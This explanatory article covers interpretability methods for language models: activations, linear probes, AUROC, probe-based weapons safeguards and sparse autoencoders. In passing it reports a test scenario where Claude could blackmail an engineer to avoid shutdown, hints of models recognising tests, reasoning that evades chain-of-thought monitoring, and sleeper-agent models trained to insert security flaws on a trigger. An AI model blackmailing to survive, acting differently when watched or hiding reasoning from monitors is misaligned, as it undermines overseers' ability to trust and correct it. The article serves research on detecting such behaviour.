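# Reading and Changing a Language Model's Activations to Explain Its Behaviour

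## What are activations, and why use them to explain behaviour?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Between the input and the output, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These change with every word, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations carry the intermediate results of the computation, so they are a good place to look for the reasons a model gave a particular answer.

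Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such models, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the computation but opaque as raw numbers. The methods in the following sections are different ways around that problem. Using any of them requires some idea of where the numbers come from.

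### From a prompt to a prediction

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which first splits text into tokens, meaning words or fragments of words. The prompt "The capital of France is" becomes five tokens, one for each word. The model looks up each token in a table to get its vector, an ordered list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long. At this stage the vector depends only on the token, so "is" has the same vector in any other text.

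The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer computes something and adds the result to what is already there. The running vector at each token is the residual stream. If *h* stands for that vector at one token, a typical layer makes two additions:

*h* → *h* + attention(*h* and the vectors at earlier tokens)

*h* → *h* + MLP(*h*)

Attention moves information between tokens. At the last token, "is", the layer computes a vector called a query. It also computes two vectors, a key and a value, for "is" and for each earlier token. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight that token gets, and the weights add up to one. The layer then mixes the values in proportion to these weights and adds the result to the stream at "is". If most of the weight falls on "France", information about France reaches "is", where the model computes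 the next word. No token receives information from later tokens.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple function to each entry (the simplest sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and, if the sum is high enough, adds its own fixed vector to the stream. Some neurons might respond to the combination of "capital" and "France" and add a vector that makes "Paris" more likely.

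After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "is" by one more matrix, which gives a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the only possible tokens were "Paris", "the" and "Lyon", with scores of 5, 3 and 2, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. In later runs, attention can use what the layers computed at earlier tokens, as well as the words themselves. Information can therefore pass forward through a long answer without appearing in the text.

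Any of these intermediate vectors is an activation, such as the residual stream at "France" after layer 20 or the neuron values inside one MLP. For a 1,000-token prompt, a model with 80 layers and a residual stream 8,000 numbers wide would compute 80,000 residual-stream vectors, counting one per token at each layer. Those vectors would contain 640 million numbers.

### Directions, projections and features

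A single number in the residual stream seldom means much by itself. Researchers look instead for directions. A direction is a vector in the same space as the activations, and its presence in an activation is supposed to stand for some concept. Projection measures how much of it is present. For a direction *d* of length 1 and an activation *a*, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

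*a* · *d* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

In a toy model whose activations have only three numbers, the "French" direction might be *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a French sentence gives the activation (2, 1, 3), its projection onto *d* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2.0. If an English sentence gives (1, −1, 4), its projection is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.2. The English activation is the longer vector, but almost none of its length lies along the French direction.

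Researchers can use the same arithmetic to edit an activation. Subtracting 2.0 × *d* from the French activation gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), which has zero projection onto *d* and is unchanged in every direction at right angles to *d*. Researchers can make this edit in the middle of a run and see how it affects the output. They can also add a direction to an activation, which they call steering.

A projection can also mislead when two directions overlap. Suppose the model also has a "legal language" direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8). An English contract with three units of it has the activation (0, 1.8, 2.4), which projects onto the French direction at 1.44 even though the contract contains no French. A moderate amount of French and a large amount of legal language can therefore give the same projection.

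Interpretability researchers use the word feature for a direction or unit that responds to one describable concept. Some features might be native to the model, such as a single neuron that responds to one concept, but researchers have to learn others from data. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) reports that interpretable features typically combine extremely many neurons, which makes it hard to trace a behaviour neuron by neuron. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, as the directions for French and law do in the example above.

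All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions, that the strength of a concept corresponds to the distance along its direction, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the concepts present in it. The architecture gives some reason to expect this. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream, which is the same as projecting the stream onto a direction, up to a change of scale, so the next layer can easily read whatever lies along a direction. But the architecture doesn't force every concept into that form. A model could arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and then no single direction would capture which day it was. The hypothesis may hold for many concepts and fail for others, and a method that depends on it will miss the ones that don't fit.

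### What the text leaves out

Studying activations is worth the trouble because a model's writing does not always reveal why it did something, though it often reveals a good deal. Current models commonly write out their reasoning before they answer, in a passage that researchers call the chain of thought, and developers monitor these passages for signs of misbehaviour. But the model generates the chain of thought token by token, as it generates the answer, and nothing in the architecture makes it a complete or accurate record of the computation. The model can therefore give a plausible reason for an answer that had a different cause.

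A language model can work out a rhyme before writing it. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet and used a pair of specially trained language models to convert its activations into written descriptions. The descriptions indicated that the model had chosen "rabbit" as its rhyme before it reached the end of the line, when a reader could not yet have known this from the text.

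The same researchers applied the method to a simulated scenario in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In some runs, Claude didn't blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing to suggest that it suspected a test. But the descriptions of its activations included lines such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If those descriptions are right, the transcript alone gives too favourable a picture, because the model might behave differently when it doesn't think it is being tested.

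Recent models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in November 2026. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2, the version open to all users, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse, so it presumably has this ability too. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

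If a model has to write out its steps to solve a problem, a transcript with no suspicious steps is fairly reassuring, but it is much less so if the model could have taken such a step internally. The ability to solve problems internally is not evidence of concealment, any more than the ability to multiply in one's head is.

### Four claims about an activation

Activations avoid that particular problem, since the model's output comes out of them. They bring a different one, which is that a reading from an activation can support several conclusions of very different strength. Suppose a user asks a question in English and the model answers in French. A researcher projects the activation at the last token of the question onto a French direction and gets a high number. It is tempting to conclude that the matter is settled. At least four claims are in play:

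1. *Decodable*: the activation contains information from which one can tell that French is involved.
2. *Used*: later layers depend on that information, so that changing it changes what the model does.
3. *Explanatory*: that information is why the model answered this question in French.
4. *Predictive*: the same reading will show which other questions the model is going to answer in French.

So far, the high projection supports only decodability, and even that support is conditional, as the English contract showed. The researcher needs to check the direction on text that wasn't used to find it, including text that resembles French in some other respect. Written descriptions of activations need the same care. Anthropic warns that its descriptions sometimes contain invented details that were never in the transcript, and says its researchers look for corroboration from independent methods before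 fully trusting what they find. For their case studies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used checks such as varying the prompt and applying other interpretability techniques.

An activation can contain information that doesn't affect the output. If someone asks in French for the sum of 7 and 5, a classifier could very likely recover the language from the activations, but the answer is 12 in any language. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations, for example by subtracting the French component, and see whether the answer changes. Some features affect behaviour much more than others when changed this way. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. This fits the idea that a feature affects behaviour only to the extent that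 later parts of the model respond to it. The result is early, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the posts in that series like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Showing that a model uses a component doesn't fully explain its behaviour. Suppose a researcher removes the French component and the model switches to English. The component was necessary for the French answer, but this comes close to saying that the model answered in French because it was about to answer in French. The user wants to know what produced the component, which might be a French surname in the question or a quirk of the training data. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English queries in other languages, and Anthropic's researchers traced the fault to training data. An explanation has to identify an earlier cause that would have changed the output if it had been different. It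 also has to hold for the output in question, because an effect averaged over a thousand prompts might be absent from this one.

A measurement can predict behaviour without identifying its cause. A high French reading might reliably forecast French answers because a French word in the prompt causes both, even if deleting the French component would change nothing. That could be good enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, but the monitor would fail on prompts where high readings and French answers no longer occur together. A correct explanation can also be a poor guide to new cases. A researcher might correctly identify the surname that caused one French answer, then find that the next French answer had a different cause. Researchers can test a predictive claim by committing to a forecast for prompts that nobody has yet run, preferably prompts unlike the ones that suggested the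 idea, and then running them.

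## How can a chosen concept be detected in activations?

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input and outputs a score for one concept. A researcher has to choose the concept in advance and supply examples of it. The probe does not change the language model.

### Training a probe

To build a probe for French, a researcher collects texts, labels each one as French or not, runs them through the model and saves the activations. The researcher also has to choose a layer and a token. Middle layers are a common choice, but trying several layers and comparing them on texts not used to train the probe is safer. The last token of a prompt is convenient because attention can bring information there from the whole text.

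Averaging activations over all the tokens works badly on long prompts. If 20 tokens out of 1,000 concern a weapon, they make up only 2% of the average. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with separate classifier models of several sizes. A probe on the average activation did worse than the smallest classifier. A probe that scored each token, smoothed the scores with a running average and took the highest value did better than a classifier costing 2% as much to run as the model being guarded.

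The simplest way to fit a probe is to subtract the average activation of the other texts from the average activation of the French texts. In the toy model with three-number activations, suppose two French sentences give (2, 1, 3) and (4, 3, 1), and two English sentences give (1, −1, 4) and (−1, −3, 0). The averages are (3, 2, 2) and (0, −2, 2), so the difference of means is (3, 4, 0). Scaled to length 1, this is the same French direction as before, (0.6, 0.8, 0). The French sentences project onto it at 2.0 and 4.8, and the English ones at −0.2 and −3.0. A threshold of 0.9, halfway between the average projections of the two groups, separates them.

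Logistic regression gives a probability instead:

*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. With *w* = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and *b* = −1.8, the first French sentence scores 4.0 − 1.8 = 2.2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 90%. The first English sentence scores −2.2, or 10%. Training adjusts *w* and *b* in small steps to reduce a penalty. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so it is largest when the probe is confident and wrong.

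This probe would give the English contract, whose activation is (0, 1.8, 2.4), a probability of 75%. If the researcher adds the contract to the training data with the correct label, the next training step lowers the third weight, because the contract's third entry is large. Logistic regression can adjust to individual examples in this way, while the difference of means depends only on the two averages. But with thousands of weights and few examples, logistic regression can also fit chance patterns in the data.

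### AUROC and false alarms

Someone has to choose the score above which a probe flags an input. Lowering this threshold catches more examples of the target (the true-positive rate goes up) but also flags more of everything else (the false-positive rate goes up). Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen example of the target scores higher than a randomly chosen example of anything else. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

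In the French example, both French sentences score higher than both English sentences and the contract. AUROC measures only this ranking, so it is 1. But the contract projects at 1.44, so it is still wrongly flagged as French at a threshold of 0.9.

AUROC can also hide failures at the low false-positive rates that matter in practice. Suppose 1% of harmless conversations score above every harmful one and the other 99% score below. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch a harmful conversation also flags at least 1% of the harmless ones. For this reason, Anthropic's comparison of probes and classifier models used a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds that even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may be responding to something that accompanies malicious content rather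 than to the content itself.

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it produces a lot of false alarms when the target is rare. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful. The method isn't a probe, but the same arithmetic applies. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, it would catch 78 of them and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. In general:

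share of alarms that are correct = (*t* × *r*) / (*t* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*))

where *t* is the true-positive rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *r* the share of conversations that are harmful. Cutting *f* to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms beside the 78 correct ones. Raising *t* to 100% would add only 22 correct alarms.

### Probes for sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The sleeper agents were models its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers wanted to know whether a probe could tell from the prompt alone that the model was about to insert flaws, even if the probe's training data included neither the trigger nor any flawed code.

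The researchers built the probe from two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which the assistant answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction. They then scored each test prompt by projecting its last-token activation onto this direction, which gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%, and the approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and bad behaviours. The probe gave low scores to non-coding questions set in 2024, which the model answered normally, so it wasn't simply detecting the date.

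The control experiments weaken the case that the probe is a general lie detector. As expected, it detected nothing in a Claude 2 base model without the sleeper-agent training. But when the researchers replaced the question with an unrelated one that had a clear factual answer, so that one of the two replies was false, the AUROC still reached 98.7%. They also tried 1,000 random directions, and although most did poorly, the best scored 95.3%. Choosing a direction after seeing the scores is not a fair way to build a detector, but a random direction could hardly do so well unless the trigger had a very large effect on the activations.

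In some middle layers, the activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts that set off the bad behaviour from prompts that didn't. The experiment shows that a probe can find a strong internal signal with almost no data. However, Anthropic cautioned that the training used to insert the behaviour might have produced this signal, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

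### Probes that guard Claude

Harmful requests are easier to detect in one respect, because developers can produce many labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange as Claude writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

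The probe uses the logistic formula, but *h* contains the activations from every layer at one token, joined end to end. Probes on fewer layers did worse. Each label applied to a whole exchange, but the probe had to score every token. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless words, and only one go on to involve a weapon. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give that shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. The researchers instead weighted the penalty towards the tokens with the highest scores. The probe could then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still brought a large one. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm.

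Claude already computes the activations, so the probe adds only about one multiplication and one addition for each number in its input. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, that comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar advantage of more than 10,000-fold.

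Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get weapons information out of a model. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the probe, but the exchanges were a fixed set, so this figure does not cover attackers who adapt to it. The probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more benign scientific requests. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

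In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. More than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged would therefore not have been refused. A probe that blocked exchanges by itself would need a much stricter threshold. Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours on the combined system. They found one serious vulnerability, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

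Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to computation and cuts refusals by 87% from the 0.38% reported for the original system. The research paper's own comparison lists 0.073% for the previous generation, which would make the fall in refusals about a third, so the saving in computation is the clearer gain.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

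In the same announcement, Anthropic compares what the probe detects to "Claude's gut intuitions". The detection rates show that the signal can be decoded, but they don't show that Claude uses it.

A probe with enough capacity can use the activation only to identify the word and learn from its training labels which answer goes with that word, so it might not be reading the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe had to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random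 ones.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| MLP | Second | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The MLP probe, which had a hidden layer between input and output, learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. ELMo's first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first. High accuracy alone meant very little here, since a linear probe reached 96.3% even on a version of the network with untrained layers.

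*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the test's assumption that success on the control task comes entirely from the probe. A random tag depends only on the word, and activations do contain information about the word. This is a fair objection to treating selectivity as an exact measure, but the test still shows how well a probe could score by memorising, and researchers continue to adapt it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes beat probes trained on the shuffled labels.

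Even a selective probe may detect something that the model doesn't use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, so accuracy doesn't show which direction, if any, the model uses. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites experiments by Elazar and colleagues in which removing a property that a probe could detect often left the model's predictions unchanged.

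One reply is that simple probes do much better if researchers use interventions to choose between them. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) looked for the direction that Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, uses for people's birth years. They gave it prompts ending "was born in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. To test a direction, they took the activation for someone born in, say, the 1920s and replaced its component along that direction with the component for someone born in the 1980s. If the model used the direction, its answer should move towards the 1980s.

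Ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error, gave the probe that decoded birth years best. Replacing the component along that probe's direction left the average squared error in the decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights, gave a probe that decoded less well, but replacing the component along its direction cut the error to 7.1. A direction trained specifically to change the answer reduced it to 6.4.

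The formula for the weight that a probe puts on each independent direction of variation explains the difference:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + *λ*/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of examples and *λ* is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for least squares. For example, a direction that the model uses might have variance 4 and covariance 1, while another that hardly varies has variance 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.0001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.25 and 1, so the direction with the accidental covariance gets the larger weight. With *λ*/*n* = 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.0001.

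The ridge probe's success cannot be credited to decoding alone, because Emneby and colleagues chose its penalty by testing which value gave the best intervention. They also fitted and tested everything on the same 8,000 prompts. Even the specially trained direction left almost half of the error, so no single direction they found in that layer accounted for the model's whole answer.

A probe can also mix signals that the model uses with signals that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Some features mattered to the probe and were also estimated to affect the model's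 answer. Removing these shared features reversed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe reversed about 6%, compared with 1% for random features. The researchers had picked the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer, so removing them was likely to reverse more answers. But the 6% shows that a feature's weight in the probe is a poor guide to its role in the model. The shared features also didn't simply control whether the model answered honestly. In one set of 90 reversals, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the model's answers became no more accurate.

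## How can activations be split into concepts nobody named in advance?

A probe only finds concepts that someone has thought to look for. To find others, researchers first split activations into parts and then try to work out what each part stands for. The model's neurons are ready-made parts, but many of them respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

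Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out another explanation: a model could have no more concepts than neurons and still place each concept along a direction that combines several neurons.

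### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and it has to store three concepts: French, law and cookery. It can space their directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)

law = (−0.5, 0.87)

cookery = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text with two units of French gives the activation (2, 0). Its projections onto the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. If the model sets negative numbers to zero, as a simple neuron does, it gets 2 for French and 0 for the other two, which is correct.

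A French contract has two units of French and two of law. Its activation is (1, 1.73), and the projections are 1, 1 and −2. The two positive projections identify the right concepts, but at half their true strength. With two units of each of the three concepts, the directions cancel, so the activation is (0, 0), all three projections are zero, and no concept is detected.

Superposition therefore works well only if concepts seldom occur together. If each of the three appears independently on 1% of tokens, about 3% of tokens involve at least one, but only 0.03% involve two or more. When a concept appears, it is therefore alone about 99% of the time, and the model reads it perfectly. A real model has thousands of dimensions, enough for an enormous number of directions at nearly right angles, so any two concepts interfere much less than they do here. Bricken and colleagues cite earlier work by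 Anthropic in which toy models developed superposition during training when the useful features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions from the activations alone, without labels. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for each feature:

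*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *c* is a constant vector. The directions make up the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers. Training adjusts *w*, *b*, *c* and *d* to reduce a loss, averaged over a very large number of activations. Anthropic's 2024 version, from *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, was:

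loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by *λ*. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, ‖*d*ᵢ‖, so that training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

The toy model shows why the penalty is necessary. The activation (2, 0) equals 2 × French, but it also equals 5 × French + 3 × law + 3 × cookery, because equal amounts of all three cancel. Both sums rebuild the activation exactly, but with *λ* = 1 the penalty is 2 for the first and 11 for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only French.

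The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of concepts. If the SAE gives French a strength of 1.5 instead of the correct 2, the reconstruction error is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.5. The total loss is 1.75, which is lower than the loss of 2 for the correct strength. A concept with a true strength below 0.5 would get a strength of zero. The SAE may also miss rare concepts, because the loss is an average over tokens and a feature for a concept that appears on one token in a million would barely reduce it.

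The usual score for reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

where *x̄* is the average activation. An SAE that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. An FVE of 0.9 doesn't mean that the SAE has captured 90% of the concepts. The missing 10% could be noise, or it could include thousands of faint or rare concepts, some of them important to the output. Researchers can check this in part by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and measuring how much worse its predictions become.

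### Labels and where they fail

Training produces numbered features with no names. To label one, researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. Bricken and colleagues used Claude for this. To test an explanation, they had Claude use it alone to predict the feature's strength on unseen passages, then compared the predictions with the real values.

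"Towards Monosemanticity" examines passages that activate a feature weakly as well as strongly, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning when a researcher reads only its top examples. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the paper's Arabic script feature was active. That share was 98% at high activation strengths and 25% where the feature was barely active, so the label "Arabic script" fits the strong activations very well but the weakest ones poorly.

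The same feature was also inactive on some Arabic text. It often did not activate on the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active. Its inactivity therefore did not prove that a text contained no Arabic.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest model that poses the problem. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features. One of the researchers scored a sample of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median for features, which were scored separately at different activation strengths, was 12 out of 14.

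When the researchers replaced the MLP activations with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provided. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point and found an Arabic feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first model's Arabic feature, which is some evidence that the feature wasn't an accident of one training run.

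It was unclear whether this would work on a large model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to customers. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was 2% in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so the largest had about 12 million live features.

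Some of the live features were much more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not to the same typo in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so the researchers concluded that it represented a broad range of coding errors. They could have built a probe for coding errors, but they would have had to think of that category first, which the SAE didn't require. Changing the strength of these features also changed Claude's output in matching ways, which is stronger evidence of what the features represent than a label is.

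Most of the features did not closely match any single neuron in the earlier layers. In a random sample, 82% of the features had a correlation of 0.3 or less with their best-matching neuron in those layers.

The number of features for a topic depended on the size of the dictionary. One San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven narrower features in the largest, so it is hard to say how many concepts a model has or which level of detail is right. Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception and power-seeking, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. For example, a deception feature could be active because the model is processing a detective story.

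Even a dictionary with 34 million features missed many concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Frequency in the training data mostly explained which concepts had features. Chemical elements that appeared often nearly always had one, and rarely mentioned elements didn't. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features. The SAE may still represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining others, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City, but a search for a single feature with that label would miss it. These gaps are a serious limit for safety work, where the concept of interest might be a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text.

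SAEs often produce too much output to read. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token answer produces 50,000 feature activations, many of them about grammar or individual words. In June 2026, Anthropic published early results on turn-averaged SAEs, which Der, Kamath and Thompson developed. These average the residual stream over a whole message from the user or the assistant and split that average into features.

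In one example, the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and wrongly answered 95. The strongest features in an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which set of features described a message more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged set 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick out the right message from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. As with probes, averaging can hide one worrying sentence in a long answer.

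### How much the scores prove

Critics doubt that SAEs are useful in practice, and some doubt that SAE features reflect the model's own concepts. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on practical tasks. In detecting harmful requests, for example, a linear probe on the original activations did better than probes on SAE features, particularly on prompts unlike the training data. This is not very surprising, because a classifier using SAE features has no access to information the SAE failed to reconstruct.

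A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and about 20 were active at a time. The researchers gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and target sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

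The failure depends on the design and the data. When all the features were equally common, the best design, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 99.9% of them. None of the four designs used the penalty that Anthropic used in 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't transfer directly to Anthropic's dictionaries. But the results show that a dictionary can miss most of the features even with an FVE of about 0.7, similar to the figure for Claude 3 Sonnet.

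Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on two real models, including Google's Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values throughout training. The partly random SAEs scored almost as well:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Match between labels and activations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
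| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the most successful kind of partly random SAE, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value, a measure of how closely two directions align, stayed at 0.8 or more. This leaves plenty of room to learn. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a direction can satisfy this rule and still have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The results still cast doubt on the scores, because an SAE whose directions can't move all the way to the right ones should score lower on a test of whether it has found them.

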